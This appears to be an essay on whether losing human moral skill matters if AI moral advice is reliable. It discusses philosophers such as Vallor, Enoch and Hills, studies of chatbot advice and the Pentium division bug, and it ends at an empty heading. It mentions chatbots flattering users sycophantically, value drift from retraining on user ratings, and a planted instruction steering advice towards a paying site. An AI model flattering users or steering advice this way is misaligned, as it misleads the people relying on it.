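# Whether the Loss of Human Moral Skill Matters if AI Moral Advice Is Reliable

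## Moral deskilling and the two views of it

Moral deskilling happens when a person loses the ability to judge moral questions through lack of practice. Vallor (2013) raised this possibility in *The Future of Military Virtue* for soldiers whose weapons would choose targets for them. The same possibility now arises for anyone who asks a chatbot what they ought to do.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants an everyday dilemma. Someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who would pay $300, and must decide whether to keep the promise. The researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for each choice. The advice to break the promise mentions what the extra $100 could buy and adds that "your uncle will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move".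 The advice to keep it appeals to trust, integrity and the uncle's gratitude.

Suppose the seller asks such a system what to do and follows its advice to keep the promise, so the uncle gets his laptop. A month later the seller asks it again, this time about whether to go to a birthday party or a concert. After ten years of this, the seller has treated many people well but has rarely worked out alone how to treat them. People disagree about whether the seller has lost anything that matters. Part of the disagreement is real, and part arises because "reliable advice" can mean several things.

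### What the skill consists of

Moral competence is the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral question, weigh the considerations and reach a defensible judgment unaided. Someone who has it can usually act on that judgment too. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, and someone who relies on an adviser hands over some of them but still uses the rest.

In the laptop case, noticing means seeing that the uncle has a claim on the laptop and is not just the lower bidder. Weighing means setting the promise against $100, which matters more to someone behind on the rent. Judging means reaching a decision and being able to explain it. Acting means turning the online buyer down, preferably without making the uncle feel that he has cost somebody $100. Curzer (2023) divides character formation similarly, into building habits of perception, passion, desire, choice and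 action. He thinks cabinet-making is a better comparison than hammering because these habits are complex.

Following Aristotle, Vallor distinguishes moral skill, which is practical know-how, from virtue, which also requires reliably acting on that know-how out of concern for the good. A politician who keeps promises only in election years may know exactly what keeping a promise involves but lacks virtue. Deskilling is a loss of know-how. It also affects virtue, because a person who sincerely wants to do well will still go wrong without know-how.

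### How the skill could fade

Sociologists of work used "deskilling" to describe machinists' loss of skill when factories bought automated machine tools. Vallor applies the idea to morality, using an old account of how people become good. On this account, nobody is born honest. A child starts by copying someone who is, tells the truth repeatedly, and gradually sees for herself what is good about it. Eventually she knows whom to tell, when, in what way and how much. Without opportunities to practise, this process stalls. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, summarises the conditions Vallor set out in a later paper (2015). The learner needs models of the skill to learn from, basic motivation, the cognitive and emotional resources, and a practical setting with enough opportunities to form the habit.

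An AI adviser mostly affects the opportunities for practice, especially practice in weighing, because the seller receives the comparison already made. How much practice is left depends on how the seller reads the advice. Landes and colleagues distinguish deference, in which a person believes something because the adviser said it, from changing one's mind after looking at the reasons and finding them good. A seller who reads the four sentences, pictures the uncle's disappointment and agrees still gets a kind of practice, but one who skims down to the verdict gets none.

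Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research proposal directed by the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes another way people could lose moral skill, one that does not rely on Aristotle. People tend to defer to automated systems, which often give verdicts without reasons. If a high court issued rulings from a machine, with no written opinions, lawyers would learn to predict the machine, and their ability to think through the reasons for a ruling would weaken. The comparison fits chatbots less well than scoring algorithms because chatbots do give reasons, but it still applies to users who never read them.

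Judging suffers differently, because the seller never finds out how good his own judgment would have been. He can't learn from a mistake he didn't make, so if he follows the advice and the uncle is offended anyway, he learns something only about the adviser. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a possible result, in which a person makes important choices on a device's advice and can justify them only by repeating the device's rationale.

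Advice on request still exercises noticing, because the seller must see that a promise is at stake before asking whether to break it. But someone who misses the uncle's claim altogether will ask only where to get the best price for a used laptop, and may get an excellent answer that doesn't address the promise. Green makes the general point in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* that people can never solve an ethical issue they fail to notice. Noticing may also depend on memories of what mattered in earlier cases, though this is conjecture. If so, years without weighing moral considerations would weaken it too.

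Acting is the least exposed to deskilling, since the seller still has to make the phone call. In this respect the advice-taker is better off than Vallor's soldiers, because an operator who supervises dozens of drones and has a fraction of a second to veto a shot gets very little moral practice.

The mechanism may be weaker than this suggests. Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills anyone is an empirical question about how people use it; computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. Hovd's deeper objection is that she treats military virtue as too special. He thinks a decent person brings a lot of moral understanding to an unfamiliar role and mostly has to learn the facts of that role. His example is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson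 grew up in a family that prized integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a scout and an active churchgoer. Hovd doubts that Thompson's actions came mainly from his experience of war.

This reply works well for targeting software but less well for chatbots. Thompson got his moral education from family, neighbours and small obligations, and people ask chatbots about the same part of life when they bring questions about uncles and laptops. If people lose practice at handling these questions themselves, they have less general competence to apply elsewhere.

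### Never having had the skill

The seller was an adult whose habits had already formed, whereas a thirteen-year-old who takes every quarrel with a friend to a chatbot is still forming them. Writers on medical training call the danger never-skilling, which is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during the years of learning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from deskilling, the erosion of a skill someone already has, and mis-skilling, in which people learn a distorted skill from a tool's errors. All three could happen to moral skill. A user whose adviser always favoured the $300, for example, would end up mis-skilled, because they would become practised and confident in a mistaken way of judging.

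Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe what never-skilling can look like in mathematics. High-school students learned a new concept, some with an AI tool that would solve the practice problems for them. Those students did better on the practice than students without AI, so the tool would have seemed successful from the practice scores alone, but they did worse on the later test, which everyone took unaided.

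Older people can be at risk too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience may meet a condition for which she has hardly any mental pattern. Likewise, a fifty-year-old who has kept promises all his life may have no practice in making decisions for a parent with dementia. If he refers every such decision to an AI from the start, he never acquires that part of the skill.

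The distinction between losing moral skill and never acquiring it matters because a person who has lost the skill remembers making her own judgments. She may notice that the advice has changed, and can perhaps relearn what she has lost. A person who never had the skill lacks that standard of comparison. A society could therefore look healthy for a generation, while its older members still knew how to judge, but have few such people afterwards.

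### Three meanings of "reliable"

If AI moral advice accurately answers the questions people ask today, the question is whether it is bad for them to lose an ability they do not currently need. Even that accuracy is a large assumption. In *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press on a study in *Science* that found chatbots so inclined to flatter their users that they gave advice liable to damage relationships. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that a dependable tool can justify letting a narrow skill go, but that language models are not yet reliably correct across the wide range of abilities, including judgment, that their users might let slide.

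The claim that advice will also stay accurate through future changes is much stronger, because the adviser itself changes. An AI system's values, meaning the considerations it in fact favours when it answers, come from training. A developer first trains a model to predict enormous quantities of text, then rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer, or that other models prefer when they apply written guidelines. The tendency to side with the uncle is stored in billions of adjustable numbers, not in a rule about promises that a programmer wrote. Each round of training shifts those numbers, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend. The developer can also rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Either change can happen while the user keeps opening the same app under the same name.

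Value drift is gradual, unintended change in the values an AI acts on, through retraining, updates or use. Suppose the developer retrains the assistant every few months on the answers that users rated highly, and sellers give better ratings when it tells them they may take the $300 than when it tells them they may not. After enough rounds, the assistant usually tells sellers they may take the money. Corruption is change to an AI's values made by an attacker, an insider or a faulty modification. For example, an employee with access to the assistant's standing instructions adds a line in favour of a resale website that pays him, and by that afternoon the assistant is promoting the site to every seller who asks for advice.

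An AI adviser can also go wrong if its values stay fixed. According to a proposal from Australian National University, AI systems learn from past data and reproduce past values, while the norms people want them to apply keep changing. Someone then needs enough moral skill to give the systems what the proposal calls "moral upgrades".

But if the advice did stay accurate through all of this, nobody would need the old skill as a safeguard. Vallor thinks people would still lose something simply by not judging for themselves. People regret the disappearance of handicrafts even when machines make equally good objects, and she holds that moral skill has far more intrinsic value than the artisan's skill.

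Finally, people may know that the advice is accurate. An adviser could be right now and always without anyone being able to tell, and then the seller who trusts it is merely lucky. If people know the advice is accurate by comparing it with their own considered judgment, at least those people must maintain their judgment. If they know it through an independent check, meaning a way of testing an answer without relying on its source, and the check involves no human moral judgment, then perhaps nobody must. Such knowledge can also go out of date. If an update replaces the model in April, the seller can learn rather little about the new model from an audit done in March.

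### The two views

On one view, the seller has lost nothing worth worrying about, just as people with calculators needn't worry if their mental arithmetic gets rusty. What matters on this view is that people keep their promises and treat each other decently. If good advice achieves this more often than unaided judgment does, insisting on unaided judgment means accepting that more people will be wronged so that others can develop morally. Landes and colleagues find this focus on outcomes common among those who favor deferring to AI advisers. The knowledge doesn't have to vanish, either. Hovd, writing about armies and other professional institutions, considers it largely unproblematic if ethical knowledge moves from professionals' intuitions into technology and institutional structures, so long as the institution still has it. People have long relied on law and custom for much of their moral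 thinking. Even Green, who is worried about moral deskilling, grants that losing old skills is partly a good thing because it frees people for more complex work.

On the opposing view, human moral competence is a safety reserve, which people keep so that someone can notice and correct failures of the AI's values. Defenders of this view can accept that AI advice is now better than what most people would come up with alone, because they are concerned about a time when it no longer is. Green compares this to flying, where pilots use the autopilot for uneventful stretches but handle take-off and landing themselves because those are the skills they would want in an emergency. He fears that if people hand their complex moral capacities to AI systems, very few will be able to notice the systems' mistakes. Vallor similarly holds that a supervisor is worthy of overriding a decision only after becoming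 expert by making similar decisions.

The two sides often concede less to each other than they appear to. The claim that losing moral skill is harmless "provided the advice is reliable" requires that the advice be accurate now, that it stay accurate through future changes, and that people have some grounds for believing in its accuracy. Those who want to keep a reserve of human moral skill usually doubt that these conditions occur together. How much of the dispute remains depends on the answers to four questions, all at least partly empirical.

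1. Does the skill fade? *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the work on moral deskilling, and it cites one quasi-experimental classroom study, with a modest effect. For now much of the evidence has to come from other skills.
2. Do people who have the skill notice bad advice when they get it? The advice to take the $300 reads quite smoothly. A reserve that nobody draws on at the right moment protects no one.
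3. Do the values of AI systems go wrong in actual use, and badly enough to matter? If they hardly ever do, keeping a whole population in moral practice is expensive insurance.
4. Could something else do the noticing, such as a second AI system, an auditor or a battery of tests? If so, the seller could forget how to weigh a promise against $100 and be no less safe, as long as the checker does not share the adviser's mistakes.

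## The argument that the loss is harmless

People who think that losing moral skill is harmless seldom write out their whole argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Moral skill is valuable only for the right actions it produces.
2. People who follow reliable AI moral advice act rightly at least as often as people who use their own skill.
3. If something is valuable only for what it produces, and a replacement produces at least as much, then losing it costs nothing that matters.
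4. So people who have reliable AI moral advice lose nothing that matters when they lose their moral skill.

Line 1 is the outcomes premise, and line 2 is the accuracy premise. Line 3 is almost obviously true, but it holds only while the replacement lasts. For example, a village that fills in its well when piped water arrives loses nothing until the pipes fail. The current accuracy of AI advice therefore supports only the conclusion that the loss is harmless for now.

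One can accept the accuracy premise and reject the outcomes premise. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* describes someone who can learn a moral fact by deferring, and could learn it alone only with substantial difficulty. Perhaps she should almost always defer, since otherwise she is likely to do something impermissible. But it might have been better if she had learned the fact without deferring, perhaps because she would then have had moral understanding as well as the answer. On this view, people who need moral advice lose something, even though they should often take it.

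### Enoch's argument for deferring

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that a person who accepts that a moral adviser is usually right can wrong others by ignoring the advice. He was answering the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that a student should not believe a moral claim from a professor of ethics without following the professor's reasoning.

Enoch's argument starts from a story that Dowding (2023) quotes at length in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*. The narrator, an Israeli, knows that whenever a war breaks out, he goes along with the public mood and thinks the war justified. Within a couple of weeks he sees it much more critically and is ashamed of his earlier view. His colleague Alon makes those same criticisms from the day the war begins. When another conflict starts, the narrator studies the facts and concludes that his side is mostly in the right.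 Alon tells him that the whole affair is wrong, and the narrator has the deciding vote on funding it.

Enoch argues that the narrator must vote against the war, even though it still seems justified to him. Alon has been right about such wars much more often than the narrator. He knows no non-moral facts that the narrator lacks, so the narrator would be deferring to his moral judgment. If the narrator votes on his own judgment instead, he puts other people at a higher risk of being wronged than he needs to. *Moral Deference*, Enoch's draft of the paper, states the general principle that, other things being equal, people must minimize the risk that they act wrongly. Enoch thinks such deference can be admirable as well as obligatory.

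Some philosophers would object to Enoch's argument on the ground that nobody is a moral expert. *A plea for moral deference* treats this as the most basic objection and rejects it as both mistaken and confused. Enoch only needs one person to be right more often than another about some class of moral questions, and most people can think of a friend whose judgment about quarrels is better than their own.

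Enoch admits that there is something fishy about moral deference. A voter who opposes the war only because Alon told him to has avoided doing wrong, but his reasons have little to do with the people the war would kill. Enoch explains that the emotions tied to moral judgment are responses to the particular things that make an act wrong, so someone who knows only that it is wrong has little to respond to. He finds the same unease wherever people have opaque moral evidence, which indicates that an act is wrong but not why. He therefore defends acting on advice, and he doesn't need the outcomes premise to do so.

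Dowding agrees that the narrator should vote against the war, but he disputes what this shows. The narrator trusts Alon because his own later judgments have repeatedly come to agree with Alon's. According to Dowding, the narrator is betting on what he himself will think once the patriotic mood has passed. Alon's cool head is useful, but the narrator must still judge whether Alon's judgment is good. To defer with good reason, he must still be able to reach his own view afterwards.

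If Dowding is right, Enoch's argument supports deskilling less than it seems. The laptop seller can trust a chatbot for the same reason the narrator trusts Alon, because he can look back a month later and see that it was right about the uncle. After ten years without practice he may no longer be able to do this, and his evidence for trusting the chatbot would then date from the years when he could. Enoch does allow other evidence of reliability, such as a good record in areas where there is reason to think morality works the same way. An old record is also still good evidence about an adviser that never changes, but a chatbot does change, so the seller needs fresh evidence, and somebody has to be able to produce it.

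Enoch's argument also includes the qualification "other things being equal", and his story concerns only one vote. A person who defers on every vote lowers her risk of wronging people each time, but she may also become a worse judge and so depend more on having the right adviser. This does no harm by Enoch's standard if the adviser stays accurate, but otherwise her habit of deferring could increase that risk, even if each deferral was sensible on its own.

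### Artificial moral advisors

Several philosophers have proposed building an adviser roughly like Alon, but available to everyone at any hour. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) imagined an AI that would monitor the physical and environmental factors affecting a person's moral decisions, point out her biases and advise her on what to do. They would tailor it to each user. They argue that this preserves a plurality of moral values and even increases the user's autonomy, because it helps her overcome psychological limits she never chose.

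In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) work out the design in more detail. They start from small failures, such as someone who cares about the environment and wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin end up. Someone else wants free-range eggs but chooses by the picture on the box. People fall short of their own standards because of emotion, bias, and a lack of information and time, and software could help with much of this.

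Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would first learn the user's values, either from direct instructions or by asking what she finds appropriate in different situations and inferring rules from her answers. It would then gather the relevant facts, compare the options against those rules and recommend the best, possibly ranking the rest. Every recommendation would have the conditional form "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant". Giubilini and Savulescu would also have moral experts install basic filters to stop the advisor from recommending killing or stealing. They accept that these filters would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing is right, and they want users to know this. Enoch's narrator, who has to vote on a war, probably couldn't use it.

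The moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose would still require its user to exercise moral skill. She supplies the values and decides whether to follow the advice, and they want her to argue with it. In their example, a person tells the advisor to apply utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good overall, and its advice is to give half her income to charity. She may decide that she should be more generous than she thought, and give a third. Or she may conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and change her principles. Either way, she has to weigh moral considerations to respond to the advice.

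Because the user supplies this advisor's moral criteria, its advice counts as accurate if it fits her values, within the filters. This makes the accuracy premise much easier to satisfy, but it also means that a person with bad values gets efficient help in acting on them. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that a user who checks the advice against her own moral criteria is checking it against the criteria she put in, though they hope that surprising answers will sometimes prompt her to reconsider.

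Current chatbots mostly lack these arrangements. A person who asks one for moral advice has usually not told it her principles, so the values in the answer come largely from the developer's training. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, objects that developers did not design chatbots as moral experts and that the chatbots' ethical assumptions usually go unstated. He cites work that found that more recent versions of ChatGPT gave rather utilitarian answers, which could steer users without their knowing it.

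The philosopher Eric Dietrich leaves out users' values. His chapter *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011) argues that people get better at being moral but cannot get moral enough for all life on Earth to flourish, because human morality has limits just as human knowledge does. In *After the Humans are Gone*, he claims that the best thing for humans and the rest of life would be to develop intelligent machines and then bring about human extinction. A person can reject that claim and still accept the more moderate idea that *AI Moral Enhancement* associates with him, which is a machine that works as an oracle and reliably gives the right answers to moral problems.

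*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects to handing moral deliberation over entirely to AI because people lose chances to develop moral reasoning and a system with fixed values takes no account of how human values change. Someone who holds the outcomes premise will not mind the loss of practice but should worry about outdated values. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* goes further and argues that even the user-guided proposals neglect autonomy.

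Few of these writers accept every part of the argument that the loss is harmless. Enoch defends deferring to a better judge but thinks something is still amiss when people do it. Giubilini and Savulescu expect AI to give good advice but want users to keep reflecting. Dietrich comes closest, since he judges human morality by its effects on life in general and thinks machines could do better.

### What to do when the adviser disagrees

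Some arithmetic shows that, if the accuracy premise is true, it is a bad policy for a person who still has her moral skill to check the AI's advice against her own judgment and overrule it whenever the two disagree.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions. Assume that the AI answers 99% of them correctly, that the person answers 90% correctly, and that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to go wrong where the AI does than anywhere else. Multiplying the probabilities gives this:

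| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 891 | 99 |
| AI wrong | 9 | 1 |

She and the AI disagree on 108 of the 1,000 questions. The AI is right on 99 of those, or about 92%, and she is right on the other 9. If she overrules it every time, she keeps her own answers and gets 900 questions right instead of 990. In Enoch's terms, she has exposed other people to 90 avoidable errors.

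She does better if she can tell which disagreements to press. When they disagree, the odds are 11 to 1 that she is wrong, so she needs a sign that is more than eleven times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Suppose she feels a particular alarm in 8 of the 9 cases where the AI is wrong and she is right, and in 5 of the 99 where the reverse is true. If she overrules the AI only when she feels alarm, she gains 8 correct answers and loses 5, finishing with 993 instead of the AI's 990. If she feels alarm in 20 of the 99, she finishes with 978 and would have done better to defer every time. So a skilled person can in principle improve on a very good adviser, but she needs to be good at recognising its mistakes, which is harder than being right 90% of the time.

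Overruling the AI is even less attractive if the two tend to be wrong on the same questions rather than independently. Suppose she is also wrong on five of the ten questions the AI gets wrong. They now disagree on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 95 of them.

Still, 99% and 90% are made-up numbers. If the AI were right only 80% of the time, it and the person would disagree on 260 questions, and she would be right on 180 of those, or 69%, so she should overrule it. The arithmetic supports deferring if she knows that the adviser is much better than she is, but she can't use it to find out whether that is true. A rise in disagreements over time might be a sign that something has changed.

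### How far the calculator comparison holds

Erler and Müller point out in *AI as IA* that a calculator does the multiplication for its users without improving their mathematical ability. Hardly anyone minds this, and defenders of AI advice would like people to feel the same way about letting an AI work out whether they should keep a promise.

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim and colleagues list reasons why the loss of fast mental arithmetic is tolerable. Calculators are highly reliable, the skill has clear boundaries, and mistakes usually do little harm. People also benefit from conditions they rarely notice, such as everyone agreeing on the answers.

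Some moral questions, like arithmetic problems, have the same answer whoever is asking. Dowding recounts an argument by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who says it would be ridiculous to phone a moral adviser to ask whether to rescue a drowning child while wearing a new suit, but nobody needs advice on that question. Sliwa's more realistic example is an engaged couple who wonder whether they may ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. People tend to seek moral advice where the answer isn't obvious, so it is often hard to establish that the advice was right. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related point that overreliance is harder to detect in ethical matters, which lack clear benchmarks for a correct answer. The comparison with arithmetic works best for the kind of advice Giubilini and Savulescu describe, where the user has settled the values and the machine only has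 to find the facts, such as which eggs are free-range.

A calculator's answers are easier to check than a chatbot's moral advice. Anyone who doubts a quotient can multiply it by the divisor to see if they get the original number, or use another calculator. Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice can ask another chatbot, but if both learned from much the same text, they may share a fault. Waiting to see what happens takes longer, and the outcome may depend more on the mood of the people involved than on the quality of the advice. Erler and Müller suggest that a certification process, perhaps designed by moral experts, could help. This seems sensible, but it relies on some people keeping their moral competence.

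Ibrahim and colleagues put the most weight on the difference in breadth between calculators and chatbots. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that $4,000 is too much for two coffees, because she judges the calculator's answer with abilities she didn't hand over to it. Studies of calculators in schools are relevant to how much of that sense of scale survives. A chatbot takes over judgment, critical reasoning and the handling of emotion together, and people need these to evaluate any information, including the chatbot's advice. A defender of the comparison could answer that nobody hands over all of this by asking one question about a laptop. That is true, so the comparison fits occasional users better than people who ask about everything.

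Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can also change from year to year while keeping the same name. Erler and Müller worry that a company might program an adviser to nudge users towards the company's own interests or those of its business partners. A calculator company has no obvious reason to make its product give wrong answers.

The stakes vary in both arithmetic and ethics. Most sums are for things like paying a bill, but some determine the dose of a drug. Moral questions range from which bin to use to whether to fund a war. The 92% calculation counts errors without weighting them by seriousness, so an adviser that is right 99% of the time could still do more harm than a person who is right 90% of the time, if its few mistakes are about the most serious questions. People may also make mistakes about such questions, as Enoch's narrator does about wars.

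### The Pentium division bug

Even the machine in the comparison can be wrong. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using a group of personal computers to study prime numbers, particularly twin primes, which are pairs that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The sum of the reciprocals of all the twin primes, (1/3 + 1/5) + (1/5 + 1/7) + (1/11 + 1/13) + ..., approaches a fixed number called Brun's constant. Calculating it as precisely as Nicely wanted required a vast number of very exact divisions.

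In March he added a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor to the group. On 13 June he noticed inconsistencies in his results. An error in his own program was much more likely than an error in the processor, so he looked for one. Over the next four months he checked the program's logic, the compiler that translated it into machine instructions, and the chips around the processor on the main circuit board. He traced the trouble to particular divisions, including 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, a member of a twin-prime pair. The Pentium got the first eight or so significant digits right and the rest wrong.

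He settled the matter by testing other machines. Pentium computers from several manufacturers all made the error, so it was not a defect in his own unit. Computers with Intel's older 486 processor did not make it. When he disabled the Pentium's floating-point unit, the part of the chip that does these divisions, and left the arithmetic to software, the error disappeared. He also found that anyone could test for the error in a spreadsheet by multiplying 824,633,702,441 by its reciprocal. The answer should be 1, but a Pentium gave roughly 0.999999996.

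By 19 October Nicely was satisfied that he had ruled out the other likely causes. He contacted Intel on 24 October and emailed colleagues on 30 October, and the news spread quickly over the internet. The errors occurred because five entries were missing from a table the chip used for division. Intel's engineers had already found the flaw that summer. Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once in 24 days for a busy user. In December Intel offered to replace any flawed chip on request, and it later took a charge of $475 million.

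Those who think the loss of skill is harmless can also cite the Pentium division bug, since nobody caught it by being good at mental arithmetic. Nicely compared results from different computers, and his spreadsheet test needed only multiplication and the knowledge that a number times its reciprocal is 1. Intel's engineers found the flaw by testing. If AI moral advice had checks like these, people might be just as safe without any moral skill.

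But the checks depended on expertise. The person who publicly exposed the Pentium flaw was a mathematician who knew what his results ought to look like and spent four months on a discrepancy that most of the chip's many owners would never have seen. He also had 486s, which did not share the fault, and he could prove his case to people who had good reason to doubt it. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has begun to undervalue promises has no equivalent of the 486 and no agreed correct answer to check against, as he had with a product that should have equalled 1. The case therefore supports keeping experts and independent machines more than having everyone practise long division, and it leaves open what an independent machine for moral questions would be.

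### How good the advice is now

The accuracy premise also needs evidence about actual systems, but most existing evidence measures what people think of the advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

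Christian Terwiesch, Gideon Nave and Lennart Meincke of the Wharton business school did a similar comparison, described in Knowledge at Wharton. They had GPT-4 answer 20 questions that the column had already answered, after showing it one sample of Appiah's writing so that the style would be similar. They then showed answers to 18 experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics), 69 MBA students and 100 members of an online panel, without saying who had written them. All three groups thought highly of the advice, and those who saw both versions found neither clearly more useful. When asked to choose, ordinary participants preferred the AI's answer 59.6% of the time.

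In a second experiment, with nearly 650 people, 72% of those who saw only the dilemma said they would not prefer an AI's answer, compared with 53% of those who read both answers with the sources marked and 46% of those who read them unmarked. Terwiesch has stopped reading the column and says that everyone now has access to "the highest quality ethical advice whenever we want to".

That is the accuracy premise, or close to it, and the experiments don't establish it. Appiah himself attributed the result to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average" in its training. An average of many people's views is often better than one person's. But in the first week of Enoch's war, the cultural average is support for the fighting, and the narrator needs someone who disagrees with it.

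High ratings would be poor evidence of accuracy even if style had no influence on them. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who is right 90% of the time, marks an adviser's answers by whether she agrees with them. An adviser that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets her approval on 892 questions out of 1,000. A flatterer that always guesses her opinion and repeats it gets her approval on all 1,000, although it is right on only 900. Most of the answers she rejects from the better adviser are ones where it is right and she is wrong.

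Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports some direct evidence of error. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to four language models and to 285 Americans. In the dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. When the researchers gave logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas to the models and to 474 new participants, the people's answers stayed fairly stable but the models' did not. The same pattern appeared with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to spend an evening with a partner or with friends.

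Cheung and colleagues also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. They found both biases in the version that Meta had tuned to be a good chatbot, but not in the version that had only learned to predict text. Maier attributes the biases to the tuning, which relies on what the company and its users consider a good answer. In Dolan's report, Maier concludes that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases, and that researchers need to test systematically for inconsistent answers. Models released since then may do better.

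The rewording test is useful because it needs no agreed moral answers. If a model gives incompatible answers to two versions of the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If it does this on 10% of pairs, at most 95% of its answers can be right, and a model that is right 99% of the time can do it on at most 2% of pairs. A tester can therefore use the test to show that an adviser falls short of 99%, but not that it reaches 99%. An adviser that told every seller to take the $300, however the seller worded the question, would pass even if that advice were wrong.

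## What accurate advice would still leave to people

Suppose the adviser's answers are right and stay right through every update. The laptop seller has relied on it for ten years, and he keeps his promise to his uncle because of its advice. If people can learn moral facts by being told them, he knows he should keep the promise, but he may still not understand why.

### Understanding why an act is wrong

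*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. A seller who has it can follow someone else's explanation of why he should keep the promise, and can explain it in his own words. If he knows that he gave his word and that his uncle is relying on it, he can conclude that he should keep it. If he knows only that he should keep it, he can work out why. He can also do this in similar cases. Suppose the uncle got the promise by lying about needing the laptop for work. A seller who understands why promises bind can see that the lie matters, but one who has learned only "keep the promise" has to ask for advice again.

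Hills thinks people acquire these abilities mostly through practice, as they learn to swim, so an adviser usually can't give them to someone. She values them partly because they help people judge new cases and partly because of what she calls moral worth, which an action has when someone does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he is responding to what he was told and not to what makes the action right, so she thinks his action lacks moral worth.

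Hills objects to trusting a moral claim that comes without reasons, but not to taking advice and assessing it critically. She also accepts that some adults should simply trust others. Her example, from the philosopher Karen Jones, is Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it and should take women's word for it. Hills treats moral understanding as an ideal that deferring usually falls short of, though she doesn't think deferring is always wrong. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, adds that even if deferring is less than ideal, people would not necessarily understand more by disregarding reliable testimony. For example, a seller who ignores the adviser and takes the $300 would gain little understanding of promises by doing so.

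*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that nothing is especially wrong with taking someone's word on moral questions. One of Sliwa's examples is Susan, whose friends are playing pranks on a new girl in her class. Susan can't tell whether this is teasing or bullying, and she has reason to distrust her own judgment because the pranksters are her friends, so she asks someone else. Sliwa thinks Susan should ask, and that reflecting further once she has the answer might only help her talk herself out of it.

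Sliwa argues that the examples that make deference look bad have some fault other than the deference. In her case of the drowning child, the man who phones for advice is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer. Since he doesn't, he should phone, just as a severely colour-blind person should ask about colours. Sliwa also thinks that asking a better judge in order to get the answer right can itself have moral worth. She finds it odd to worry about how much credit the man gets for the rescue that follows, just as it would be odd to worry about the credit due to a weak swimmer who called on a friend to jump in. "Ultimately, what matters is that we do the right thing," she writes, which comes close to the outcomes premise.

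She also points out that an adviser can give reasons, for example by telling someone that a remark would be cruel. A user who reads a chatbot's reasons could therefore gain some of the understanding that Hills wants.

Sliwa makes a good case for asking for advice, but not for asking about everything. In one of her examples, Maria has no self-confidence and decides to defer to her husband on every moral decision from then on. Sliwa finds this very troubling and thinks Maria seems to have given up as an agent. She doesn't blame moral testimony in particular, since she would object just as much if Maria let him decide what she wears and eats. But someone who has taken a chatbot's advice on everything for ten years is more like Maria than like Susan.

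The philosopher Robert Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions reliably and asks what its users would lack. He thinks they would lack more than understanding. His character Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he looks up the basic judgments, such as whether needless pain is bad, and reasons flawlessly from there. Ursula is bad at explaining her actions and following sophisticated explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel has more of the abilities on Hills's list, yet Howell thinks Ursula has something admirable that he lacks. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* also criticises Hills's account as too narrow, partly because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If these critics are right, an adviser could explain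 every answer perfectly and its user could still lack what Howell admires in Ursula.

Howell also worries that a belief someone takes from the app may not connect with the rest of what she thinks. She may not see that it conflicts with her other moral views, and her praise and blame of others may then seem arbitrary, which makes her hard to trust. Hills replies that a belief taken on trust can fit with someone's other beliefs, and that people who "just see" that something is right can hold isolated views too. Trusting a reliable adviser might even be a first step towards a more coherent outlook, though that probably depends on what the person does with the advice afterwards.

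### Noticing that there is a question

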